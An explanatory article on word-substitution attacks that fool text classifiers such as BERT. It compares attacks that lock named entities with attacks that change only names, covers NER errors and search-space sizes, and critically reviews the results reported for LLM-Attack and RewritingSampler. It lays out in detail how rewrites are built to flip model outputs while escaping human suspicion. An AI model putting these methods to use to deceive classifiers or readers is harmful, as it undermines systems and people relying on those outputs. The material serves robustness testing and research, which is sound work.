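# Named entities as a constraint on adversarial text: which words may change, and how text is encoded for the search

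## Adversarial text, named entities and the two opposite constraints

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, although the correct answer has not changed. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each value in a photograph of a panda by .007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

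Small changes can also fool models that process text. For example, replacing a word or two in a positive film review can make a model classify it as negative, even though any reader would still see it as positive. Researchers look for such rewrites mainly to test models, and sometimes to train better ones. The search needs rules because a rewrite that changes the text's meaning may also change the correct answer, in which case the model's new answer is not a mistake.

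A named entity ("name" for short) is a word or phrase that names a particular person, place, organisation or similar. Adversarial attacks and tests constrain names in two opposite ways. Many attacks use a names-fixed constraint, which keeps every name and lets other words change, since changing a name can change the facts. Other attacks and tests use a names-only constraint, which lets only the names change, on the ground that names often have no bearing on the right answer. The phrase "a constraint on named entities" fits both, so it is useful to check which words an attack keeps fixed.

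### Why text is harder to alter than an image

By definition, an adversarial change doesn't have to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls the belief that it does a common misunderstanding, since the change only has to cause a mistake. Invisibility is still useful with images because it leaves no doubt that the right answer is still "panda".

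Alzantot and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a reader can perceive every change to a text. An attacker can brighten a pixel imperceptibly, but cannot change "toured" by a similarly small amount because words are discrete.

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains the difficulty through the usual optimisation problem. For an image x, the task is to find the x' that minimises the distance ||x − x'|| while the model gives x and x' different labels. For words, it is unclear how to measure distance, since replacing "UK" with either "Britain" or "France" changes one word. The minimisation also requires a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises as each number in the input rises. Goodfellow and colleagues needed just one gradient for the panda image, and moved every value by the same small amount in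 whichever direction raised the error. Words are not numbers, so they cannot be shifted slightly in this way.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as a change that fools the model and also satisfies stated constraints, because two different texts are never indistinguishable. F is the model, x is the original text and x' is the changed text. G(F, x') is true when the attack has reached its goal, and C_1 to C_n are yes-or-no tests on the pair (x, x'). The tests may concern meaning, grammar, the overlap of characters, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. For example, changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails the test of meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but could make a reader suspect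 tampering.

None of these methods checks whether the correct label has changed. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) counts x' as adversarial when F(x') ≠ y*, where y* is the correct label of the original text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that the altered text has the same label. The constraints must make that assumption true. Where they fail, the correct output changes along with the model's output, and the example loses its purpose, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) observes.

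In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) separate the assumption that the rewrite keeps the meaning from the assumption that it keeps the label. A rewrite that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too. Morris and colleagues give the exception of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

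Replacing the people named in a positive film review changes its meaning, but the review stays positive. Attackers who keep names fixed are trying to preserve the meaning, while those who change only names rely on just the label staying the same.

### Tokens, embeddings, padding and names

The instructions that Thorne and colleagues (2018) wrote for *FEVER*, a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia, include the sentence "Barack Obama toured the UK." Before a language model can process this sentence, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The simplest split gives six tokens: Barack, Obama, toured, the, UK and the full stop. In practice, software may split a rare name into several tokens, and an attack that keeps the name unchanged must then keep all of them unchanged.

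The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of d numbers, so a text of L tokens becomes an array of L rows and d columns. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) started from ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers each. At that length, the Obama sentence becomes a 6-by-300 array.

Embeddings restore part of what text lacks because they are lists of numbers, so one can measure distances between them and compute gradients with respect to them. But a point between two embeddings usually corresponds to no word, and words with close embeddings can differ in meaning. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that a word's neighbours include opposites, such as "fast" and "slow", and related words, such as "English", "American" and "Australian". This is a serious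 problem for names, because replacing a name with its nearest neighbour may well move the event to another country.

Texts differ in length, but models process many of them at once in arrays of one shape. Software therefore usually pads short texts with filler tokens, which have no content, until all the texts are the same length. Padding the example to ten tokens adds four fillers.

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and assigning each a type. The term also refers to software that does this. In the example, a good NER program labels "Barack Obama", at positions 1 and 2, as a person and "UK", at position 5, as a place. An attack under either constraint needs this list of positions first, and any mistake in the list makes the attack lock the wrong set of positions.

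### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that builds every attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. Their opening example is a film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier built on the language model BERT rates positive with 99% confidence. An attack named TextFooler changes "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier rates the result negative with 100%. (BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, but a large part of this literature attacks it.)

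The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded. For TextFooler, any wrong label counts as success. Other goals are more specific. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on a translation system in which "100°F" was changed to "102°F" in the English input and "22°C" appeared in the German output.

The transformation generates candidate changes. In TextFooler, it replaces a word with one of its neighbours among embeddings adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Under the constraints, the new word must be close enough to the old one and the same part of speech, and the embedding of the whole text must stay similar enough. Stopwords, such as "the" and "by", may not change.

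The search method decides which word changes to try and in what order. TextFooler ranks the words by their importance to the model's answer and replaces them in that order until the predicted label changes.

The search matters a great deal because texts that fool the model are sparse, even though almost every film review has one close to it. Yang and colleagues could fool BERT on more than 89.7% of reviews from the IMDB dataset by changing 4.5 words on average. But in more than 90% of the regions they examined around the original texts, random substitutions left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9.

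One way to find adversarial token substitutions is to use gradients with respect to the token embeddings. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies this older technique to large language models. At each of several randomly chosen positions, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 50 vocabulary tokens that should raise the model's error most. A random token in the same position serves as the control. Under the constraints on names, the positions are chosen deliberately rather than at random.

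According to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, an ordinary constraint filters candidate texts after the transformation has produced them, whereas a pre-transformation constraint restricts beforehand which words may change. A pre-transformation constraint is exact because it depends only on the original text and the position. If "UK" is at position 5 and that position is off limits, "UK" stays, and the program spends no time on candidates without it.

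A check made after the substitution usually compares a similarity score with a threshold, so whether "France" passes depends on the threshold and on how well the score reflects a changed name. TextAttack can compare a candidate with either the original text or the most recent version. If it uses the most recent version, a series of small permitted changes may add up to a large one.

A rule about which positions may change does not restrict what goes in them. If only names may change, the rule would still permit "Barack Obama toured the Tuesday." A names-only attack therefore also needs a rule about what may replace a name, for instance only another name of the same type.

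### The two constraints, formally

Write the original text as x = (x_1, …, x_n) and the altered text as x' = (x'_1, …, x'_n), leaving the padding aside. Let N be the set of positions that hold names. Then:

Names-fixed: x'_i = x_i for every i in N.

Names-only: x'_i = x_i for every i outside N.

In the example N = {1, 2, 5}, and every locked position under one constraint is free under the other.

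| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Barack | Obama | toured | the | UK | . |
| Names-fixed | locked | locked | free | free | locked | free |
| Names-only | free | free | locked | locked | free | locked |

Jia and colleagues have a notation for the same idea. Each position i has a set S(x, i) of allowed words, which always includes the original word x_i. Locking a position means shrinking its set to {x_i}.

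Only the unaltered text satisfies both constraints. An attack may satisfy neither. Roth and colleagues mention one, by Ren and colleagues, that replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary and names with frequent names of the same type from texts with a different label.

The formulas assume that each token is replaced by exactly one other token. If "UK" becomes "New Zealand", the sentence grows to seven tokens and the full stop moves to position 7. A program that compared the texts position by position would report a violation of names-only, even though only a name had changed. An attack must therefore either accept only replacements with the same number of tokens or track which positions correspond. Padding keeps the array at ten rows but does not correct the shift.

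TextAttack can implement both constraints with one pre-transformation rule, UnmodifiableIndices, which takes a list of locked positions. Locking the positions in N makes the attack names-fixed, and locking all the other positions makes it names-only.

### How many texts there are to search

The constraints differ enormously in how much they leave to search. Suppose a text has 20 words, 3 of them names, and each word has 15 possible substitutes. A free position then has 16 options, counting the original word, and a locked position has one. The number of candidate texts is the product over all positions:

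Names-fixed: 16^17, or about 2.95 × 10^20.

Names-only: 16^3 = 4,096.

Both counts include the original text. The formula in Yoo and colleagues, (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each, excludes it. A computer that tested a thousand candidates per second would finish the names-only search in about four seconds and the names-fixed search in more than nine billion years. Real texts can have even more candidates. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271 for IMDB reviews in which nearly every word may change.

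A names-only search can be exhaustive. If none of the 4,096 texts fools the model, the list of tested texts is proof that the model is robust to every combination of those names. A search that keeps the names fixed and varies 17 other words has to rely on shortcuts, so it may find nothing even when an adversarial example exists.

Many attacks limit how many words may change. With at most three changes among the 17 free words, the names-fixed count falls to 2,325,856, which the same computer would finish checking in under 40 minutes. Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed limit, the checking time grows only polynomially with text length. The gap therefore comes mostly from how many words may change together and has little to do with names as such.

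Assuming 15 substitutes also biases the comparison toward ordinary words, because a thesaurus lists few synonyms for "toured", while the supply of surnames is almost unlimited. With 1,000 candidates for each name, the names-only count passes a billion, but matching 16^17 would take about 6.7 million candidates per name.

The size of the search space also affects how to interpret an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the search found an adversarial example. Yoo and colleagues stress that a larger space amounts to a looser definition of what is valid. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with one simple greedy search, and the success rate was 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% depending on which of three combinations of synonym source and constraints they used. Replacing the greedy search with a more computationally intensive one raised the lowest rate only to 42.7%. A names-fixed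 attack that succeeds more often than a names-only attack may therefore do so only because its search space is larger.

### When a name may change

In their study of constraints, Morris and colleagues quote the line "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" from a film review labelled "positive". Replacing the three names with any others would keep the label positive but change who is being praised. TextFooler kept the names and changed the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". That rewrite satisfies the constraint that names stay fixed, but it loses the meaning and probably the label as well.

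*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether sentiment models are unaffected by changes of name, as they should be. Its method, CheckList, swaps a place or a person in a message to an airline and counts a failure when the predicted sentiment changes. In November 2019, changing places caused failures in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft's commercial sentiment service, 20.8% for Google's and 14.8% for Amazon's. Changing persons caused failures in 2.4%, 15.1% and 9.1% of cases, respectively. The services are old, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the method to large language models.

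Each such failure is a names-only adversarial example, provided that the name was irrelevant. A name may matter even in a review. Calling a film worthy of Hitchcock is a compliment, but replacing Hitchcock with a notoriously bad director turns it into an insult.

"Barack Obama toured the UK" is different because it is a claim about a particular man and a particular country, and the task is to decide whether evidence supports it. The FEVER instructions give "Barack Obama visited France" as an example of changing it into a new claim, whose label can't be inferred from the original's. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a similar collection, also has annotators substitute entities, and its instructions warn that the modified claim may be supported or refuted.

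Whether a name may change can differ even within a single task. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models that judge whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both questions leaves the correct judgement unchanged, but replacing Donald Trump with John Green in only one of them turns two duplicates into different questions. BERT wrongly changed its answer in 11.8% of the tests with the same change in both questions, and failed to answer "different" in 35.1% of those with a change in only one. Whether a name may change depends on whether the label depends on the name in that place, which neither the name nor the task determines alone.

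Keeping names fixed helps preserve the meaning of a factual claim but doesn't guarantee it. Replacing "toured" with "visited" does no harm, but replacing it with "fled" changes the claim even though every name stays the same. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) substituted both names and other words when building *HoVer*, a fact-checking dataset, to produce claims that the evidence might no longer support. One procedure replaced a word that was neither a name nor a stopword with one predicted by BERT. The other used NER to find a name and replaced it with another of the same type. Since neither procedure determined the new claim's label, five crowd-workers judged each altered claim against the evidence, and only claims on which at least three agreed were kept.

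## A word-substitution attack that skips names: LLM-Attack

An IMDB reviewer wrote that the title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" made them expect a spoof. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to predict replacements for a word from the words around it, changed the title to "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, give this as an example of a "named entity split", where an attack changes only some of the words in a name. No film has the new title, and a reader notices at once that something is wrong.

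Besides splitting names, BAE sometimes reversed a text's opinion or made it ungrammatical. In a review of a Rita Hayworth film, it kept her name but changed "silly film" to "wonderful film". In another text, it changed "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi". Wang and colleagues built LLM-Attack to avoid all three faults. It gets synonyms from a large language model and is constrained to leave names unchanged.

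### How the attack chooses and replaces words

LLM-Attack needs no gradients. The attacker only submits texts to the classifier and sees how probable it considers each label. To find out how much word i matters, the attack replaces it with the placeholder that BERT uses for unknown words and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I_i = P(y* | x) − P(y* | x^(i))

Here x is the original text, y* is its correct label and x^(i) is the text with word i hidden. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a review that praises "some fine acting". Suppose also that the probability falls to 0.60 when "fine" is hidden and to 0.93 when "some" is hidden. Then "fine" scores 0.35 and "some" scores 0.02, so the attack tries "fine" first. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 queries, or 281 for an IMDB review of average length.

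The attack sorts the words by score and keeps the top 40% as candidates for replacement. In a 22-word text, that is eight words.

The scores don't distinguish names from other words. If a classifier learned from many glowing reviews of one actor's films, that actor's name could rank near the top. LLM-Attack therefore runs the NER component of spaCy, an open-source language library, and skips every word that spaCy marks as part of a name.

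For each remaining candidate, the attack gives ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese large language model, the sentence and the word, and prompts it for synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning, syntax and grammar, with the closest in meaning first. Wang and colleagues settled on 15 synonyms per word after trying different numbers on 50 IMDB reviews. Each prompt uses the current version of the sentence, so the model generates later synonyms to fit the substitutions already made.

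Asking a language model for synonyms in context combines what the two older attacks do separately. TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours among embeddings, regardless of the sentence. BAE looks for words that fit the sentence, but these can change its meaning, since "bad acting" fits most sentences as well as "fine acting" does. Later attacks also use a language model to choose substitutes. For example, one baseline in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instructs the model to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning.

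Several other limits apply besides the one on names:

- The attack may change each word only once, and may change at most 40% of the words.
- A new word must be the same part of speech as the old one, and the distance between their embeddings may not exceed 0.5.
- Stopwords must stay. Wang and colleagues add pronouns to the list because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
- The new text must score at least 0.9 for similarity to the old one on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a whole sentence into one embedding.

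Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder often fails to detect antonyms. They use it mainly to discard replies in which ChatGLM-Pro returned something other than a list of words.

These limits overlap. Changing "Must" to "I" in the film title replaces a verb with a pronoun, so a working part-of-speech filter should have blocked it even without a rule about names.

### What the constraints did to the success rates

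Wang and colleagues drew 500 test texts from each of three collections of positive and negative reviews. Texts average 22 words in MR (Movie Review), 280 in IMDB and 154 in Yelp. The target was BERT, which correctly classified 87.8% of the MR texts, 92.4% of the IMDB texts and 97.0% of the Yelp texts before any attack. The attack success rates are percentages of these correctly classified texts, which number 439 for MR.

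TextFooler and BAE each ran twice, once with their original settings and once with all of LLM-Attack's constraints.

| Attack success rate | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, shared constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, shared constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

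On MR, the constraints cut TextFooler's successes from 394 texts to 138, while LLM-Attack succeeded on 112. On all three collections, LLM-Attack did better than constrained BAE but worse than constrained TextFooler.

Wang and colleagues seem right to conclude that the original constraints did little to restrict the rewrites. But the results don't show that most of the lost successes depended on changing names, because the shared constraints were applied together and any of them could have blocked a given rewrite. Yoo and colleagues' experiments on Yelp show how much the choice of constraints can matter. Wang and colleagues attribute BAE's larger drop to a constraint unrelated to names. TextFooler already limited the distance between word embeddings, so the shared limit changed it less than it changed BAE.

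To measure the effect of names, one would run each attack with and without the name rule, keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

### What the two judges could and could not detect

A lower success rate may be acceptable if the remaining rewrites are better. Wang and colleagues hired two people to judge successful examples from LLM-Attack and from the constrained versions of TextFooler and BAE. They measured "validity", the share of judgements that matched the review's true label, which automatic constraints don't check. LLM-Attack scored 89.1%, TextFooler 78.3% and BAE 77.2%. The original reviews scored 90.2%, so LLM-Attack's rewrites were almost as easy to label correctly as the originals.

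The difference in naturalness was larger. The judges suspected that a computer had altered the text in 13.0% of cases for LLM-Attack, 39.1% for BAE and 56.5% for TextFooler. The judges and GPT-4 also compared the rewrites directly. In more than half of the comparisons, both picked LLM-Attack's version as the hardest to detect, the most grammatical and the easiest to understand.

The sample seems to have been small. All seven percentages could come from as few as 92 judgements per attack, with each of the two judges reading 46 texts. With that sample size, LLM-Attack's lead over TextFooler would be ten judgements on validity and 40 on suspicion. Another pair of judges might well have erased the lead on validity, but probably not the lead on suspicion.

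Multiplying success rate by validity score gives an estimate of how often each attack produces a valid adversarial example. On MR, the rate is about 23% for LLM-Attack and 25% for constrained TextFooler. On IMDB, it is about 48% for LLM-Attack and 60% for constrained TextFooler. The estimate is crude because it applies one validity score to every collection, but it suggests that LLM-Attack's advantage is how natural its texts look, and that constrained TextFooler may produce more valid ones.

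All three attacks in the comparison followed the name rule, so the differences between their results are not evidence about names. Those differences most plausibly come from where the attacks got their synonyms.

The judges' task would also have revealed little if one attack had been free to change names. Swapping one actor for another rarely alters whether a review is positive, so validity would barely change. A mangled title might raise suspicion, but a clean swap to another real actor probably would not. The judges also rated "meaning", but this referred to how understandable a text was, and a review that praises the wrong actor is still understandable. A better test would use factual claims and ask whether the new text still states the same facts.

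The example that Wang and colleagues discuss at most length contains no names. It is an MR review promising that patient viewers will "be rewarded with some fine acting". TextFooler changed "rewarded" to "recompense" and "fine" to "wondrous", and BAE changed "fine" to "bad". LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged", and both judges liked that version best, although few people would write it. TextFooler and BAE had failed on this sentence under the shared constraints, so the example compares LLM-Attack under those constraints with the other two under their original, looser settings.

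### When the NER software is wrong

LLM-Attack locks M, the set of positions that spaCy marks as names, which may differ from N, the set of positions that actually hold names. If spaCy misses a name, the attack may change it, and no later step checks for this. Ordinary words that spaCy wrongly marks as names stay locked.

If an attack must keep names fixed, it may change a name that the tagger missed, and with it the text's meaning. Wrongly marking an ordinary word as a name only makes the attack somewhat less successful. The risks are reversed if the attack may change only names. A missed name then just shrinks the search, but a wrongly marked word can be replaced, and it is perhaps the one that carries the reviewer's opinion.

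Recall (R) is the share of real names that the software finds, and precision (P) is the share of the names it marks that are real. The usual summary score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), combines the two, and this section gives it on a scale of 0 to 100.

NER programs rely heavily on capital letters. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, trained a neural NER model on ordinary news text and tested it on lowercased news text. F1 fell from 92.45 to 34.46. Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, got almost the same result with a similar model, and a simpler model's F1 fell to 0.4, which means it found almost no entities. In their tests on OntoNotes, a larger and more varied collection also used to train spaCy's English models, the losses were smaller but still serious.

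Both groups found that adding lower-case copies of the training text repairs most of the damage (Bodapati and colleagues added upper-case copies too).

| F1 | Ordinary training, normal text | Ordinary training, lower case | Mixed training, normal text | Mixed training, lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhew and colleagues, news | 92.45 | 34.46 | 91.67 | 89.31 |
| Bodapati and colleagues, OntoNotes, stronger model | 88.7 | 66.6 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
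| Bodapati and colleagues, OntoNotes, simpler model | 87.6 | 38.9 | 87.5 | 83.2 |

Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, repeated the experiments of Mayhew and colleagues. They got slightly lower scores in almost every case but confirmed that mixed training works best.

This matters for LLM-Attack because the MR collection is entirely in lower case, so its reviews would mention "michael apted" rather than "Michael Apted". Wang and colleagues print their MR example with an initial capital but do not mention restoring capitals before running spaCy. If they did not restore them, the name rule probably protected a smaller share of the names in MR than in IMDB.

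That is another reason to doubt that names explain the fall in success rates. The constraints reduced TextFooler's successes by 65% on MR but only 23% on IMDB. If locked names were the main cause, the loss should be larger where spaCy could find more of them. Text length seems a better explanation. One changed word is a much bigger part of a 22-word text than of a 280-word one, so it is more likely to push the similarity score below 0.9. A short text also has fewer other words to try.

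spaCy may cope with lower case better than the models in the table did under ordinary training. Explosion's *Introducing spaCy v2.2*, by the company that develops the library, acknowledges lower accuracy on text with inconsistent capitals and describes a partial remedy, which is to convert some of the training text to lower case. It gives no score for lower-case text. Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, later tested four NER tools, including spaCy, and still found large drops for all of them when names lost their capitals.

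Das and Paik also capitalised words at random, which lowered the scores nearly as much. A program that relies on capitals can therefore miss "ohio" and can also mistake a capitalised ordinary word for a name.

Entity recognizers mislabel words in film reviews too. Rubrix's *Explore and analyze spaCy NER pipelines*, a software tutorial, ran spaCy's small English model on 50 IMDB reviews. The words that the model most often marked as persons included "gore" and "Oscar". The first mistake would stop a names-fixed attack from changing "gore", which may well matter to the verdict on a horror film. The second would not affect such an attack, because "Oscar" is still a name and should stay fixed anyway. But a names-only attack that replaced each name with another of the same type could replace the award's name with a person's, such as "Emily".

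Even when spaCy works as intended, it marks more than names. Explosion lists 18 entity types for the small model, including dates, percentages and amounts of money. An attack that locks everything spaCy marks will also lock the number in "two stars". This helps in a review, because changing the number could change the correct label.

How well spaCy finds names depends on the model, and Wang and colleagues do not specify which one they used. On ordinary text, the small model has an F1 of 84.6. spaCy's *What's New in v3.0* gives 85.5 for the large model and 89.8 for a slower one based on a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT. More recent systems are only a little better. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for the task, and the best reached 93.85 on news and 91.28 on OntoNotes.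 The models often gave names the wrong type, which Zhan and colleagues attribute partly to the datasets' detailed labelling rules. F1 counts a name with the wrong type as a mistake, but the type does not matter to an attack that only needs to leave the name unchanged, so the scores somewhat understate how well the software works for this purpose.

Performance also varies widely by entity type. Explosion's figures for a later version of the transformer model show a recall of 96.7% for persons but only 58.2% for titles of works such as films, books and songs. Skeptric's blog post *Book NER as a Work of Art* reports that the transformer model did quite well at finding book titles in online comments and that the smaller models did not work. "Stupid Teenagers Must Die", the example that Wang and colleagues use to argue for the name rule, is thus the kind of name the rule is most likely to miss.

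Even with good recall, the software can miss names in a long review. If a review has ten names and the software finds each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all ten in only 35% of such reviews. The attack will leave most of the missed names unchanged, because it changes only some of the words. But it starts with the words that affect the classifier most, so a missed name is most likely to be replaced when the classifier's answer depends on it. The limit on embedding distance may not prevent this, since different names can have similar embeddings.

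## Rewriting a whole sentence while its names must remain

"Turkey is put on track for EU membership" and "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership" report the same news, but a BERT classifier labeled the first as world news and the second as business. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, turned the first into the second with their RewritingSampler attack. The sentences differ at four word positions, and no new word resembles the one it replaced: "Turkey" became "EU", "is" became "puts", "put" became "Turkey" and "EU" became "full".

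LLM-Attack could not produce this rewrite, because it keeps names in place and replaces other words only with synonyms. RewritingSampler lets names move, as long as each one remains somewhere in the text.

### How the sampler works

RewritingSampler starts from a copy of the original text and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a position at random and hides the word there.
2. BERT reads the remaining words and gives each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary a probability, p_lm, of filling the gap.
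3. An "enforcing" distribution, p_enforce, gives each entry a second weight, which is high if the entry would keep the text similar to the original.
4. The sampler multiplies the two weights and draws an entry at random, in proportion to the product.

An entry therefore has a good chance only if it fits the sentence and also keeps it close to the original. For an entry z, the enforcing weight is

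p_enforce(z) = exp(−κ × max(0, σ − s(z)))

Here s(z) is the cosine similarity between the original text and the text with z in the gap. Xu and colleagues represent a text by the sum of its words' embeddings, leaving out stopwords, and take the embeddings from GloVe, a widely used ready-made set. The weight is 1 if s(z) reaches the threshold σ. Below σ, it falls exponentially at a rate set by κ.

With their values of κ = 1,000 and σ = 0.98, a candidate's weight falls steeply once its similarity drops below 0.98. A candidate with a similarity of 0.979 keeps 37% of its weight, and one with 0.97 keeps less than a twenty-thousandth. Suppose the sampler hides "toured" in "Barack Obama toured the UK", and BERT assigns "left" twice the probability of "visited". If "visited" gives a similarity of 0.985 and "left" only 0.975, the sampler is still about 74 times as likely to draw "visited".

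The calculation has to be fast because every step compares 30,000 candidates. Many entries in BERT's vocabulary are fragments of words, whereas GloVe has embeddings only for whole words. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an embedding for each fragment, so that, for example, the embeddings of "hyper" and "parameter" add up to roughly the embedding of "hyperparameter". The program then sums the embeddings of the unchanged fragments once and adds each candidate's embedding to that sum.

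The sampler keeps every word it draws, even one that makes the text worse. On news articles it makes 50 passes over each text with σ at 0.98. If none of the results fools the classifier, it makes another 50 with σ at 0.95.

The acceptance rule comes only after the search. A rewrite u of the text x counts as a success if it fools the classifier and meets two conditions:

ppl(u) ≤ λ × ppl(x)

cos(R(u), R(x)) ≥ ε

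R is the sum of GloVe embeddings, and ppl is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2. For a text of l words with probability p(x), ppl(x) = p(x)^(−1/l). If GPT-2 assigns every word of the original a probability of 1/50, the original's perplexity is 50, and with λ = 2 the rewrite's perplexity may not exceed 100. The perplexity condition is meant to keep the text grammatical, and the cosine similarity condition is meant to preserve its meaning.

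### A name may move but not disappear

Xu and colleagues added the rule about names partly because the sampler removed names more easily than it added them. They find names with Stanza, a named-entity recognition program. The sampler skips any step in which it picks the last remaining occurrence of a name.

Unlike the names-fixed constraint, the rule requires only that each name in the original still occurs at least once after every step. The sentence about Turkey shows how a name can move under this rule. One possible order of steps is:

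1. Turkey is put on track for EU membership.
2. Turkey is **Turkey** on track for EU membership.
3. **EU** is Turkey on track for EU membership.
4. EU **puts** Turkey on track for EU membership.
5. EU puts Turkey on track for **full** membership.

At first, the sampler cannot change either name. Once "Turkey" occurs twice, the sampler can replace the first occurrence with "EU". It can then change the "EU" near the end, because the sentence now contains another. BERT gives the intermediate sentences a low probability, so such moves are presumably rare.

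The rule also lets the sampler add names. In one published sample, the rewrite of a report on Nokia's plans for its phones mentions a "US" market that the original does not.

### Results against TextFooler

Xu and colleagues compared RewritingSampler with TextFooler on six datasets. Four of them, AG (news by topic) and MR, Yelp and IMDB (reviews), are classification tasks. In the other two, SNLI and MNLI, a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the attack rewrites only the hypothesis.

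The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack. For the classification tasks, the strict setting is λ = 2 and ε = 0.95, and the loose one is λ = 5 and ε = 0.90. For SNLI and MNLI, ε is 0.90 and 0.80.

| Accuracy after attack (%) | TextFooler, strict | RewritingSampler, strict | TextFooler, loose | RewritingSampler, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
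| AG | 84.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| MR | 60.1 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 26.9 |
| Yelp | 49.1 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| IMDB | 26.7 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| SNLI | 78.4 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 40.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 64.6 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 61.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 19.1 |

(MNLI has two test sets. The AG figures are for replacing one word at a time. Replacing five neighbouring words at once lowered accuracy in the loose setting to 49.3%.)

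RewritingSampler did better everywhere except on MR in the strict setting, where it was slightly worse. The abstract's claim of a better success rate on all six datasets is therefore a little too strong. On Yelp, where BERT's accuracy was 97.0% before the attack, the strict figures correspond to attack success rates of about 76% for RewritingSampler and 49% for TextFooler.

The comparison between RewritingSampler and TextFooler is not quite even. The acceptance rule measures similarity with the same GloVe sums that guide RewritingSampler's search, while TextFooler uses a different encoder. But the acceptance rule doesn't check names, so only RewritingSampler has to keep them.

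The largest gains are on SNLI and MNLI, where I would expect the label to change most easily. An SNLI hypothesis averages eight word fragments. If the premise describes a man playing a guitar, changing "A man is performing" to "A woman is performing" replaces one common word with a close neighbour, and the premise no longer implies the hypothesis.

 

### What the samples show

Xu and colleagues did not have people judge whether the rewrites kept their meaning, so the best evidence is the published samples. Many of them change the facts. In the original of one football report, David Akers kicks a field goal that helps the Eagles beat the Cleveland Browns 34 to 31. In the rewrite, the kicker is "Davidritzkers", the score is "21-to-22", and an unnamed team "routs the Eagles".

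The name was probably garbled because the program works with word fragments. If BERT splits "Akers" into "A" and "kers", replacing "A" with the fragment "ritz" joins both "ritz" and "kers" to the preceding word. The rule should have prevented this, since "Akers" occurs only once. Either Stanza missed the name or the program failed to protect all its fragments, and Xu and colleagues do not discuss which.

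In a baseball story, "Kapler" in the headline became "Katum". The rule may have worked as designed, because "Gabe Kapler" still appears in the next sentence. But the rewritten text omits "Tokyo", which occurs only once in the original.

Dates and numbers changed too. The date of a report on cattle exports went from August 30 to October 20, 2004, and a 15-month ban became a 20-year one. Protecting the names of people and places does not protect these details, although a changed date can make a claim false just as a changed name can.

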